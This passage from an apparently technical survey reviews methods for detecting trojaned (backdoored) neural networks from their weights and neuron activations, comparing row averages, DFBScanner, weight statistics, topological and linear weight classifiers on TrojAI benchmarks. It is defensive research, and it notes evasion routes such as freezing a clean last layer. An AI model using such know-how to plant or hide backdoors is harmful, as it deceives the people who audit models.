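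Heavier poisoning made the signature clearer. The correlation between Q and the share of poisoned training data was 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers. On German traffic signs, where Fields and colleagues trained 20 clean and 40 trojaned networks of one architecture, Q separated the two groups completely. To check whether the extra images in the target class could explain the effect, they tested target classes with 210 and 2,250 training images, and the target class's row stood out in both cases.

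They then tried networks trojaned with TrojanNN. This attack starts from a trained network, picks influential internal neurons, constructs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains only the later layers. The target's row was a clear outlier in face-recognition and speech-recognition networks. In speech recognition, the effect was almost twice as large when the attacker had picked neurons in a fully connected layer rather than a convolutional one.

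The method missed the trojan in an age-recognition network because the target's average, though it rose as predicted, had started unusually low. In the made-up example, the trojan raised the last average by 0.021, from −0.007 to 0.014. If the row had started at −0.040, the same rise would have left it at −0.019, among the other seven, and a defender who had only the finished network couldn't have told that it had risen.

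### When the signature is missing

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested the row averages on a wider collection of 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers. The method detected 64.08% of the trojaned networks and flagged 11.43% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues re-tuned the threshold for every combination of architecture and dataset, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the drop.

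The results depended heavily on the architecture. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues planted eight kinds of patch trigger in several architectures. The table shows how many trojaned networks were detected from the row averages, next to the results of DFBScanner, their proposed detector.

| Architecture | Row averages, CIFAR-10 (of 32) | Row averages, traffic signs (of 40) | DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 (of 32) | DFBScanner, traffic signs (of 40) |
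|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 32 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 31 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 40 |
| Small CNN | 1 | 34 | 8 | 40 |
| PreactResNet-18 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 37 |

PreactResNet-18 differs from ResNet-18 mainly in applying its ReLUs before the convolutions instead of after them. Unless another ReLU follows the last block, its features can be negative, and then the argument for a higher row average fails. This may explain the zeros, although Yu and colleagues don't test it. The method also failed on vision transformers, which don't normally have a ReLU before the last layer either. Reese and colleagues likewise tie the signature to networks whose last features can't be negative.

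Yu and colleagues' own explanation starts from the condition a trojan has to meet. Let f(x) be the features of a clean image and δ the change the trigger makes to them. The target class t beats every other class j by a margin Δ if

(wₜ − wⱼ) · f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ

where w is a class's row and b is its bias, a constant that the last layer adds to the score. Training can meet this condition in several ways. If the trigger moves the features a long way, row t can line up with δ and grow. If δ is small, as it often is for faint triggers, a larger row doesn't help much, and training adjusts a few weights in the row or raises the bias.

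In trojaned networks trained on CIFAR-10, the statistic that set the target class apart varied. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target's row of weights looked ordinary, but its bias was the largest of any class. In a GoogleNet, the row's median was ordinary, but its upper quartile was the highest of any class. In two PreactResNets, the row had a longer tail of low weights, which pulled its average down.

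DFBScanner computes 62 indicators for each class. Twelve are basic statistics, including the mean and variance of the class's row of weights, its L1 and L2 norms, the bias, and the average cosine distance to the other rows. For each of these twelve, DFBScanner also computes four measures of how far the class lies from the rest, such as a z-score. The remaining two indicators combine the z-scores of the mean and the bias.

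The detector then works in three steps:

1. It averages a selection of the indicators into one score per class, which gives a vector s with as many entries as there are classes.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between s and c, the average score vector of clean networks with the same architecture and dataset: s · c / (‖s‖ ‖c‖).
3. If the similarity is below a threshold λ, it reports a trojan and names the class with the highest score as the target.

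The comparison with clean networks helps detect all-to-all trojans, where every row changes and no single row necessarily stands out. DFBScanner detected all 120 such networks in the test.

The next table gives the share of trojaned networks detected, followed by the share of clean networks flagged. The small benchmark is the collection of 1,410 networks described above, and the full one has 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean networks.

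| Dataset | Row averages, small benchmark | DFBScanner, small benchmark | DFBScanner, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 15% / 45.5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.67% / 7.58% | 88.33% / 1.52% | 90.16% / 7.14% |
| Traffic signs | 75.69% / 8.97% | 99.03% / 0% | 98.41% / 0.67% |
| TinyImageNet | 42.5% / 4.55% | 97.86% / 2.27% | 98.21% / 7.14% |
| All | 64.08% / 11.43% | 97.17% / 0.95% | 97.22% / 4.19% |

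Yu and colleagues report a 0.95% false-alarm rate in their abstract, but the rate on the full benchmark is 4.19%. At that higher rate, if 1% of the networks being checked were trojaned, there would be about four false alarms for every correct one. This may be acceptable for a first check, since DFBScanner needs only about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the file. The gradient-search methods in the comparison took between seconds and hours.

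Yu and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs no images, but they used 160 clean and 864 trojaned reference models to choose the indicators and λ for each combination of architecture and dataset. When they configured the method with a random half of the attacks, detection on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 90.16% to 88.17%.

They also tried it without labelled reference models. They mixed three trojaned networks into the clean ones for each combination and looked for networks whose score vectors were unlike the rest. This found 51 of the 54 trojaned networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This method works only with many networks of the same kind, most of them clean.

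On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected 80% of the trojaned VGG-16 networks and only 66% of the trojaned small CNNs. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the several fully connected layers at the end of these networks, which can spread out the trojan's effect so that less of it shows in the last layer. An attacker can also take the last layer from a clean network and freeze it while planting the trojan in the earlier layers, which hides most trojans from DFBScanner but somewhat reduces accuracy. The tests cover only image classifiers.

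### Statistics from every layer

The TrojAI teams computed statistics for every weight tensor (the block of weights belonging to one layer), not just the last layer's, and used a classifier to determine which ones matter. Reese and colleagues describe the main families of statistics. In the table, w stands for the N weights of a tensor, s for their standard deviation, and σₖ for the singular values of the tensor written as a matrix A.

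| Statistic | Formula | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | (1/N) Σ wᵢ | many weights shifting in one direction |
| Standard deviation s | √((1/N) Σ (wᵢ − μ)²) | a wider or narrower spread |
| Skewness | (1/N) Σ ((wᵢ − μ)/s)³ | a longer tail on one side |
| Kurtosis | (1/N) Σ ((wᵢ − μ)/s)⁴ | a few extreme weights |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p, over the bins of a histogram | weights bunching together or spreading evenly |
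| Frobenius norm | √(Σ aᵢⱼ²) = √(Σ σₖ²) | larger weights overall |
| Nuclear norm | Σ σₖ | larger weights, or more directions in use |
| Stable rank | (Σ σₖ²) / σ_max² | one direction dominating the others |
| Condition number | σ_max / σ_min | a wider gap between the strongest and weakest direction |

The statistics in the first few rows respond differently to a small change. Suppose a layer has 10,000 normally distributed weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and an attacker sets one of them to 0.2. The mean moves by only 0.00002, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 17.6 because it depends on the fourth power of each weight's distance from the mean. A trojan that shifts many weights slightly in the same direction would move the mean and leave the kurtosis almost unchanged.

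Singular values add information about structure that the size of the weights doesn't contain. For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, they are simply the entries. The 2 × 2 matrix with 4 and 3 on its diagonal has a Frobenius norm of √(16 + 9) = 5 and a stable rank of 25/16 ≈ 1.56. The matrix with 5 and 0 on its diagonal also has a Frobenius norm of 5, but its stable rank is 25/25 = 1. The norm can't tell the two apart, while the stable rank registers that the second matrix stretches its inputs in one direction only. (Reese and colleagues print the same formula for the L2 norm and the Frobenius norm. With that formula in the denominator, every matrix would have a stable rank of 1, so the denominator has to be the largest singular value.)

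A trojan could plausibly change the singular values of a weight matrix. Yu and colleagues describe trojan training as adding a multiple of the trigger direction δ to the target's row of the matrix. This change has rank one, and if it is large enough, it produces one large singular value and lowers the stable rank. Detectors can use the largest singular values directly, or summarise the whole spectrum by its mean, deviation and entropy, as they do for the weights.

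The singular values of a layer's weights depend on how the weights are arranged into a matrix, while the mean and kurtosis do not. A convolutional layer with 64 output channels, 3 input channels and 3 × 3 filters has 1,728 weights. They can be arranged as a 64 × 27 matrix or a 192 × 9 matrix, and the two have different singular values. A detector therefore has to use the same arrangement for every network.

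The developer of a detector must also choose whether to compute each statistic per layer or per channel. In a layer with 64 channels, if the mean of one channel rises by 0.064, the mean of the layer rises by just 0.001, and the change may disappear among the normal differences between networks. Reese and colleagues find that per-channel statistics often capture important differences. But each statistic then produces 64 numbers instead of one, and with a few hundred reference models a classifier can easily overfit them. The channels of hidden layers also have no fixed order, unlike the red, green and blue channels of an image, so channel 17 of one network needn't correspond to channel 17 of another. The row averages of Fields and colleagues are also per-channel statistics, but sorting them avoids this ordering problem.

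### Curvature

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss L with respect to the weights, with entries ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in different directions. Reese and colleagues suggest that trojans can alter these eigenvalues and that measuring them might help with deep networks, where simpler statistics may fail, but they report no detection scores for this approach. The Hessian depends on data because the loss does, so a detector that uses it does not analyze the weights alone.

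*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) trained a small network of about 12,500 weights on clean digits, then trained it further to insert a trojan with a faint noise pattern as the trigger. On clean images, 127 directions accounted for 90% of the Hessian's total eigenvalue mass, but the weight change from this second stage lay mostly in the flat directions outside them.

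One would expect this from a successful attack, because the attacker wants the network to keep working on clean images, and moving along a flat direction hardly changes the loss on them. The largest Hessian eigenvalues, computed on clean data, would then show little sign of the trojan. But a result from one toy network doesn't establish that the same holds for larger ones.

### Why the norms don't behave as expected

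*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* compared the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned ResNets among the image classifiers of TrojAI's round 11, from September 2022. The norms overlapped so much that classifying by them had an accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing, even though a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger.

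The norms still contained some information. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.64 on held-out networks when given the norm of each weight tensor separately. The paper doesn't explain why these features work. A trojan may change the balance between layers rather than the average norm. For example, in a hypothetical two-layer network, norms of 3 and 5 have the same average as norms of 5 and 3, but a classifier that receives both numbers can distinguish them.

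An accuracy of 0.64 is too low to be useful on its own, and it weakens the simple claim that trojans make weights larger. That claim may hold better for LoRA adapters, since *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters in one set.

### The statistics in competition

The most complete results for weight statistics come from the TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which included Erichson and Mahoney. Their pipeline computes the statistics for the suspect network's weight tensors and passes them to a classifier such as a random forest or gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Reese and colleagues give these results:

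| Task | Round | Running time (minutes) | Cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, first round | 12 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Malware, second round | 17 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Malware, third round | 18 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 14 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 16 | 17 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Language processing | 15 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
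| Object detection | 13 | 2,059 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The running time covers all the networks in a round. Round 13 took over 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed eigenvalues for many tensors. Everything else took less than an hour.

A higher AUC doesn't always come with a lower cross-entropy. Round 12 has a higher AUC than round 15 but a higher (worse) cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues attribute the variation to occasional mistakes made with high confidence. Suppose a detector gives 99 networks a probability of 0.95 for the correct label and one network a probability of 0.0001. The 99 networks contribute about 5.1 to the total loss, and the other one contributes about 9.2. The average cross-entropy is 0.14, nearly three times what it would be without that one network, which hardly changes the AUC.

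Cross-entropy can also be poor when a detector ranks every trojaned network above every clean one. If it gives two clean networks probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92 of being trojaned, and two trojaned networks 0.97 and 0.99, its AUC is 1.0 and its cross-entropy is about 1.2. This can happen when the test networks differ from the reference models in a way that raises all the scores together. The remedy is to choose a new threshold, which requires some labelled networks of the new kind.

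A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The ICSI pipeline was barely better than this in round 13 and clearly worse in round 18. Its round 18 probabilities were therefore misleading at face value, but an AUC of 0.72 shows that its ranking still carried some information.

Reese and colleagues don't explain why the third malware round was so much harder than the first two. For round 13, the 2024 paper on linear weight classification notes that the training and test networks had different distributions and triggers, and that only one method, which used trigger inversion, scored above 0.8.

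The SRI International team used coarser summaries and got weaker results. They described each layer by 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, and trained a classifier that ignores the order of the layers. Its AUC was 0.98 on game-playing agents, 0.88 on the object detectors of August 2022, 0.77 on language networks and 0.67 on the first malware round, where ICSI reached 0.99. Reese and colleagues suspect that layer order matters and that the histograms lose too much detail.

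The team also tried histograms of the loss gradients on inputs with candidate triggers. This raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.91 on the first malware round and from 0.68 to 0.90 on the image classifiers of round 11. On the object detectors of round 13, the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing, perhaps because the candidate triggers didn't set off the real trojans. The method also loses the main convenience of weight analysis because it needs inputs and a way to find candidate triggers.

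In Round 11, a linear classifier on individual weights reached an AUC of 0.99, while per-tensor norms gave an accuracy of 0.64 and 100-bin weight histograms an AUC of 0.68. The trojans had left clear traces in the weights that the norms and histograms mostly did not capture.

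## What do graphs of neuron activity add?

Weight statistics don't show what a network does with an input. With white-box access, a defender can also run the network and record each hidden neuron's activation, or how strongly it responds. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for trojans in the pattern of neurons that are active together. Starting from the neuroscience saying "neurons that fire together, wire together", they counted two neurons as linked if their activations rise and fall together, even when no weight connects them directly.

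### From activations to twelve numbers

The method has six steps:

1. The defender runs n inputs through the network and records every neuron's activation on each one, so neuron i gets a list of n numbers.
2. For each pair of neurons, in whatever layers, they compute the correlation ρᵢⱼ between the two lists.
3. They turn it into a distance, wᵢⱼ = 1 − ρᵢⱼ. Two neurons that always move together are at distance 0, unrelated ones are at 1, and neurons that move in exactly opposite ways are at 2.
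4. They raise a threshold t from 0, joining two neurons as soon as their distance is at most t and filling in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are there.
5. They record the values of t at which groups of neurons merge and at which loops appear and vanish.
6. They summarise these values in 12 features and train a small neural network on the features of labelled reference models.

Steps 4 and 5 are known as persistent homology, a technique from topology, the mathematics of connectedness and holes. Every neuron starts as its own group, and when two groups merge, one of them "dies". A loop is a closed chain of linked neurons around a gap. It is born at the threshold where the last link closes the chain, and it dies at the threshold where filled triangles cover the gap. The difference between these thresholds is the loop's persistence. Noise in the correlations mostly produces loops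 that die almost as soon as they are born, so the persistent ones are more likely to reflect something real about the network.

Take four neurons arranged in a square, with neighbours at distance 0.2 and the two diagonal pairs at 0.6. Below t = 0.2 there are four groups. At 0.2 all four sides appear. Three of them are enough to merge everything into one group, so three groups die at 0.2, and the fourth side closes a loop. The loop stays open until t reaches 0.6, when the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square. Its persistence is 0.4. If one of the sides were 0.5 instead, the groups would still merge at 0.2 but the loop would live only from 0.5 to 0.6. (The numbers are simplified. With ordinary Pearson correlations, four sides of 0.2 force at least one diagonal down to 0.4 or less, so a real loop like this would die sooner.)

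For the square, the average death time of the groups is 0.2 and the maximum persistence of a loop is 0.4, and both quantities are among the 12 features. Unlike per-channel weight statistics, they don't depend on the order of the neurons, and a network of any size gives the same number of features. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) names poor transfer between architectures as a drawback of topological methods that work on weights instead of activations.

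### Short cuts between early and late layers

Zheng and colleagues first checked whether neuron activity is correlated differently in clean and trojaned networks. They trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits and ran the poisoned training data, including the triggers, through all 140. Groups of neurons merged at lower thresholds in the trojaned networks, so their neurons were more strongly correlated on average. The most persistent loop also lasted longer in the trojaned networks. Both differences were significant at the 1% level.

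They then examined which neurons the most persistent loop contained. In the trojaned networks, it often included a link between an early layer and a late one, and in the clean networks it hardly ever did. Zheng and colleagues call such a link a short cut and compare it to a reflex arc. A trigger is usually a small local pattern that early neurons can detect, and the late neurons that determine the label have to follow them whenever the trigger appears. The short cut is a strong correlation rather than an extra connection, so the signal still passes through the layers in between.

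The supplement to the paper gives a weaker version of this finding. Zheng and colleagues defined the length of a link as the number of layers it crosses and measured it on triggered inputs only. The links that merged groups were longer in trojaned networks (p < 0.001). For loops, they averaged the length of the longest link across each network's 500 most persistent loops, and the difference was less clear (p = 0.017). Only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had loops with distinctly long links, and they leave open what sets those ten apart. Such short cuts are therefore at best typical of some trojaned networks, and a defender who found none could conclude very little.

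There is also some doubt about whether the mark is specific to trojans. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) applied the same procedure to CIFAR-10 photographs, with 70 clean ResNet-18 networks and 70 more for each of eight trojan attacks. Almost all the attacks left a topological signature, but some networks without a trojan had signatures too. Some of these had been trained on "unlearnable" photographs, which contain a faint added perturbation that stops a network from learning much of use. Others were face classifiers that relied on a person's gender to predict other attributes. In the classifiers for blonde hair, the five most persistent loops had an average persistence of 0.138, against 0.088 after a training method that reduces the bias.

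Dolatabadi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want one test for every kind of unintended cue a network can learn. In a trojan detector, it causes false alarms, much like those from natural trojans in TrojAI. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), death times also correlate with a network's generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on training data and on new data, so two clean networks that generalise differently can also differ on these features.

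### How far the theory goes

For the first of the paper's two theoretical results, Zheng and colleagues set up a toy problem in which the class depends on a point's first coordinate, and the trigger shifts the point along the second coordinate and flips its label. They then wrote down by hand the weights of two small networks, one that solves the clean problem and one that solves the trojaned problem. Each network has two hidden layers of four neurons.

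They compare the loops of the two networks by the bottleneck distance, which pairs the loops as closely as possible by birth and death and takes the largest remaining mismatch. A loop without a partner counts as half its persistence. They report a proof that the distance is at least 0.9. In the proof, with Pearson correlation, the eight neurons of the trojaned network form a loop that is born at about 0.42 and dies at about 1.33, while the clean network has no loop. The persistence of this loop is the difference, 0.91, so the bottleneck distance is about 0.46 by the paper's own definition. The stated 0.9 looks like the persistence.

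The networks clearly differ either way, but an example with hand-set weights doesn't show that training produces such a difference. Zheng and colleagues concede that the example need not resemble a real trojaned dataset and say it only demonstrates feasibility. They called the result a theorem in their June 2021 preprint and a proposition in the conference version.

The second result concerns measurement error. It gives a number of inputs that is enough to estimate the births and deaths of N networks to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

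n ≥ 16R⁶ (log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

Here m is the largest number of neurons in any of the networks, R is an upper limit on the products of activations that go into the correlations, and r is a lower limit on each neuron's average squared activation. The required number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of m, so it rises slowly with network size. But the constants can make it large. With R = 1, r = 0.5, N = 140, m = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 578,000 inputs, while the whole MNIST training set has 60,000 images. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Even with unlimited inputs, the theorem guarantees only that an observed gap between particular networks is real. It gives no reason to expect a gap between trojaned and clean networks in general.

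### Detection without the trigger

Without triggered inputs, the detector has only a few clean images per network. Zheng and colleagues generate more from these by repeatedly setting a random pixel to a random value. The trojaned and clean networks still differed significantly on the altered images.

That result is convenient, but the reflex-arc explanation doesn't easily account for it. A single changed pixel rarely resembles a trigger, so the early neurons that respond to the trigger should mostly stay inactive. The features must then reflect some broader change in the trojaned networks, perhaps the generally stronger correlations.

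For the main test, they trained 120 to 140 networks, half of them trojaned, for each of four combinations of architecture and dataset. The trigger was a reversed λ in a random corner, and it made the trojaned networks label one source class as one target class. A fifth set had 54 clean networks and 57 with a "label-consistent" trojan, which the attacker plants without changing any labels. The last two rows of the table are image classifiers from the first TrojAI round. In each case, 80% of the networks served as reference models and the rest as test networks.

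DFTND, one of the rival methods, compares the last hidden layer's response to a clean image with its response to an adversarially altered one. "Correlations only" is a classifier that uses the five largest singular values and some norms of the same correlation matrix, without any topology. Other detectors summarise weight matrices in much the same way. The figures are AUCs.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | Litmus patterns | Correlations only | Topological |
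|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | n/a | 0.87 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | n/a | 0.69 |

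Topology adds a lot to the plain correlations on the first four sets, but nothing on the label-consistent trojans, where the correlations alone already separate the networks perfectly. The topological detector scores lower on the TrojAI networks, so testing the correlations alone would have been most informative there, but Zheng and colleagues did not do so. On the TrojAI DenseNets, the detector's accuracy was 62%, against 63% for litmus patterns.

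The high scores on the first four sets also come from easy conditions. The reference models and the test networks share an architecture, a dataset and the shape of the trigger, and a test set of a fifth of 120 networks has only 24. The small sets probably lowered the scores of litmus patterns too, as Kolouri and colleagues had used far more reference models. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues call the topological method highly competitive, but they repeat the paper's own conclusion almost word for word, so this is not an independent judgement.

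### Inputs and cost

The detector needs white-box access, a few clean images for every network and a set of labelled reference models. In the TrojAI test, each network came with about 200 clean images.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of neurons, because m neurons have m(m − 1)/2 possible links and m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 possible triangles. In their preprint, Zheng and colleagues give timings for 1,496 neurons per network, which makes up to 558,013,236 neurons, links and triangles in total. With 10,000 neurons there would be up to about 167 billion. They save work by ignoring links beyond the threshold at which the last loop dies, which left only about 660,000 elements in the easiest case they list. On one processor core of a machine with 250 GB of memory, the main computation took 28 seconds per network on average and about two and a half minutes in the slowest listed case.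 These times include extracting the loops themselves, which a defender needs for finding short cuts but not for the 12 features.

Real networks have many more than 1,496 activations. A single convolutional layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions has 65,536. For large networks, the defender has to choose a subset of neurons or pool their activations, and a short cut between neurons left out of the sample won't appear in the graph.

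### Later detectors

Follow-up work on activation graphs seems scarce, and *Be Persistent* is the closest thing to an independent test. The most similar later detectors leave out either the graph or the activations.

*TEN-GUARD* (2024) also uses activations, but compares networks with one another. It uses tensor decomposition, which breaks a large block of data into a few shared patterns, to measure how strongly each pair of networks correlates. A network that correlates significantly with a known trojaned one counts as trojaned. In an example with 38 ResNet-50 networks from TrojAI, this method found 19 of the 22 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3 of the 16 clean ones.

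*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) builds its graph from weights rather than neuron activity. In the basic version, the nodes are the inputs and outputs of the network's last layer, and the links carry the layer's weights. Each node gets a few statistics of its weights, such as the mean, minimum and maximum. A graph neural network then classifies the graph by repeatedly updating each node from its neighbours and averaging over all nodes. Some versions add a graph of the first convolutional layer.

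DeBUGCN reached 85.4% accuracy on 752 classifiers from the first TrojAI round. It scored 87.6% on the ResNets alone and 84.1% on the DenseNets, compared with the 77% and 62% that Zheng and colleagues reported for their topological detector. Vartak and colleagues did not run the topological detector themselves, and the two papers split the networks differently. The DeBUGCN figures are also somewhat optimistic, since they come from whichever of several variants did best on the test networks. Even so, DeBUGCN leads by 22 points on the DenseNets, and it works without clean images and without running the suspect network.

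## Can a classifier learn from the raw weights?

DeBUGCN and the weight statistics both reduce a layer to a few numbers per neuron or per tensor before classification. The designer of such a detector has to guess which summaries a trojan will change, and that guess can easily be wrong, as it was for the norms and histograms that did poorly on TrojAI's round 11. The alternative is to use every weight as a feature and have the classifier learn from the reference models which ones matter. The classifier then has far more features than reference models to learn from.

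### One coefficient per weight

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues ask whether clean and trojaned networks are linearly separable. They are if some weighted sum of a network's weights lies above a threshold for every trojaned network and below it for every clean one. The classifier is logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · T + b))

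Here T is the list of the network's weights, v holds one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. The score is above 0.5 whenever v · T + b is positive.

Each coefficient belongs to a position in the list, so the method needs networks of the same architecture, and Huster and colleagues train a separate classifier for each one. They leave out tensors whose size varies, such as the last layer of networks with different numbers of classes. The algorithm then has six steps:

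1. Flatten each network's tensors into one long list, always in the same order.
2. Rank the tensors. For each one, fit a logistic regression to that tensor alone on part of the reference models, and compute its AUC on the rest. Repeat this with several splits, average the AUCs and keep the 25 best tensors.
3. Rank the individual weights in those tensors by |AUC − 0.5|, where the AUC is that of a classifier that uses only this one weight. Keep the top 1,000.
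4. Normalise, by dividing each tensor by the standard deviation of its values.
5. If all the networks were fine-tuned from one pretrained network, subtract the pretrained weights.
6. Fit the logistic regression to the 1,000 remaining numbers, with a penalty on large coefficients. Cross-validation on the reference models sets the strength of the penalty.

The third step is to find weights that a linear classifier can use, meaning those where a higher value consistently indicates a more suspicious network or consistently indicates a less suspicious one. The ranking depends on how far a weight's AUC is from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. Weights with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.11 rank equally high because both are 0.39 away, and the classifier can give the second a negative coefficient.

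Ranking tensors first keeps the largest ones from crowding out the rest. A language network may have a normalisation layer with 64 values and an embedding matrix with 20 million. Even if the 64 values are the best evidence of a trojan, embedding values that score well by chance will fill the top 1,000. With 50 clean and 50 trojaned reference models, the AUC of a weight unrelated to the trojan varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Among ten million such weights, several hundred will have an AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance. The tensor ranking offers some protection because it scores each tensor on networks that were not used to fit its classifier.

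### Why subtract the pretrained network?

Subtracting the pretrained weights does not by itself make clean and trojaned networks easier for a linear classifier to separate. If v · T + b separates the two groups, where T is a network's list of weights and r is the pretrained network's list, then v · (T − r) + (b + v · r) gives every network the same score. For example, suppose a single weight is 0.50 or 0.51 in clean networks and 0.53 or 0.54 in trojaned ones, so that a threshold of 0.52 separates them. Subtracting a pretrained value of 0.50 moves the four values to 0.00, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, and the threshold to 0.02.

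Subtraction still helped in practice. It raised AUC on the TrojAI leaderboard from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10, from 0.97 to 0.99 in round 11 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. In the two game-playing rounds, 14 and 16, the scores were the same with and without it, as expected, because those networks were trained from random weights and had no common starting model to subtract.

Huster and colleagues say that subtraction works especially well together with normalisation, but they don't explain why or say which comes first, and the order matters. For example, fine-tuning might change three weights of one network by 0.02, −0.01 and 0, and the same weights of another network, trained for longer, by 0.04, −0.02 and 0. If the defender subtracts first and then divides by the standard deviation, the two lists of changes become identical, and a coefficient learned on one network fits the other. If the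 defender divides first, the pretrained values determine the standard deviation because they are much larger than the changes, and the second network's changes remain about twice as large as the first's. Subtracting first therefore probably helps by letting the classifier use the direction of the change regardless of its size. Monitoring methods for fine-tuned language models, such as *Watch the Weights* (2025), also use the difference from the base model, but to recognise individual inputs that set off a trojan.

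### Results on the leaderboard

The table compares the algorithm, without any sorting, with the best competing method in each round.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier: AUC / cross-entropy | Best rival: AUC / cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.17 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.29 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
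| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.34 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.06 |

The linear classifier had the best AUC only in round 11, tied in two rounds and did worse than other methods in two. That is still a good result for such a simple method, because most of the competing methods were tailored to a particular round, while Huster and colleagues used one algorithm for every round. On the shifted test networks of round 13, the classifier did no better than guessing.

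The raw-weight classifier's weakest result in the table is in round 16, where its cross-entropy equals that of always predicting 0.5. Its ranking of the networks was still useful, but its probabilities weren't. The ICSI team's weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.95 in both rounds 15 and 16, slightly worse than the raw weights in round 15 but better in round 16. Using every weight therefore doesn't always improve on a good set of summary statistics.

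Removing the tensor ranking lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.91 in round 15 and from 0.89 to 0.82 in round 16, but barely lowered it in rounds 10 and 11. Among variants that sorted the weights but didn't subtract, removing normalisation lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.93 in round 11 and from 0.91 to 0.83 in round 15.

### Neurons have no fixed order

The linear classifier relies on position 17 in one network's list meaning the same as position 17 in another's. Permutation symmetry can make this false. For example, a layer might have two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron has incoming weights 0.9 and −0.1, and the second has 0.2 and 0.4, so the flattened list is (0.9, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4). The next layer multiplies the first neuron's output by 1.5 and the second's by −0.5, then adds the results. For the input (1, 1), the neurons output 0.8 and 0.6, and the next layer computes 1.5 · 0.8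 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.9.

Swapping the two neurons together with their outgoing weights changes the list to (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, −0.1). The result is −0.5 · 0.6 + 1.5 · 0.8, which is still 0.9, and the output is unchanged for every other input too. A classifier that has learned to treat a high first value as a sign of a trojan would score these two networks differently, although they compute the same function. A layer with n neurons has n! orderings, a 90-digit number when n = 64. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to end in any of them.

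Huster and colleagues remove the problem by sorting each tensor's values. Both lists above become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9). After sorting, each position holds the weight of the same rank in every network, from smallest to largest. The classifier can then learn, for instance, that the fifth-largest weight of some layer tends to be higher in trojaned networks.

Sorting keeps every value but loses the information about which weights belong to the same neuron. The list (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1) also sorts to (−0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9). Its neurons compute 1.3 and 0.1 for the input (1, 1), and with the same outgoing weights the network outputs 1.9 instead of 0.9. A classifier that takes sorted weights as input gives both networks the same label.

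The next table shows the AUC with and without sorting. The networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge started from random weights, and the round 11 networks started from pretrained ones.

| Source | Architecture and data | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | CNN, MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
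| Challenge | Vision transformer, German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
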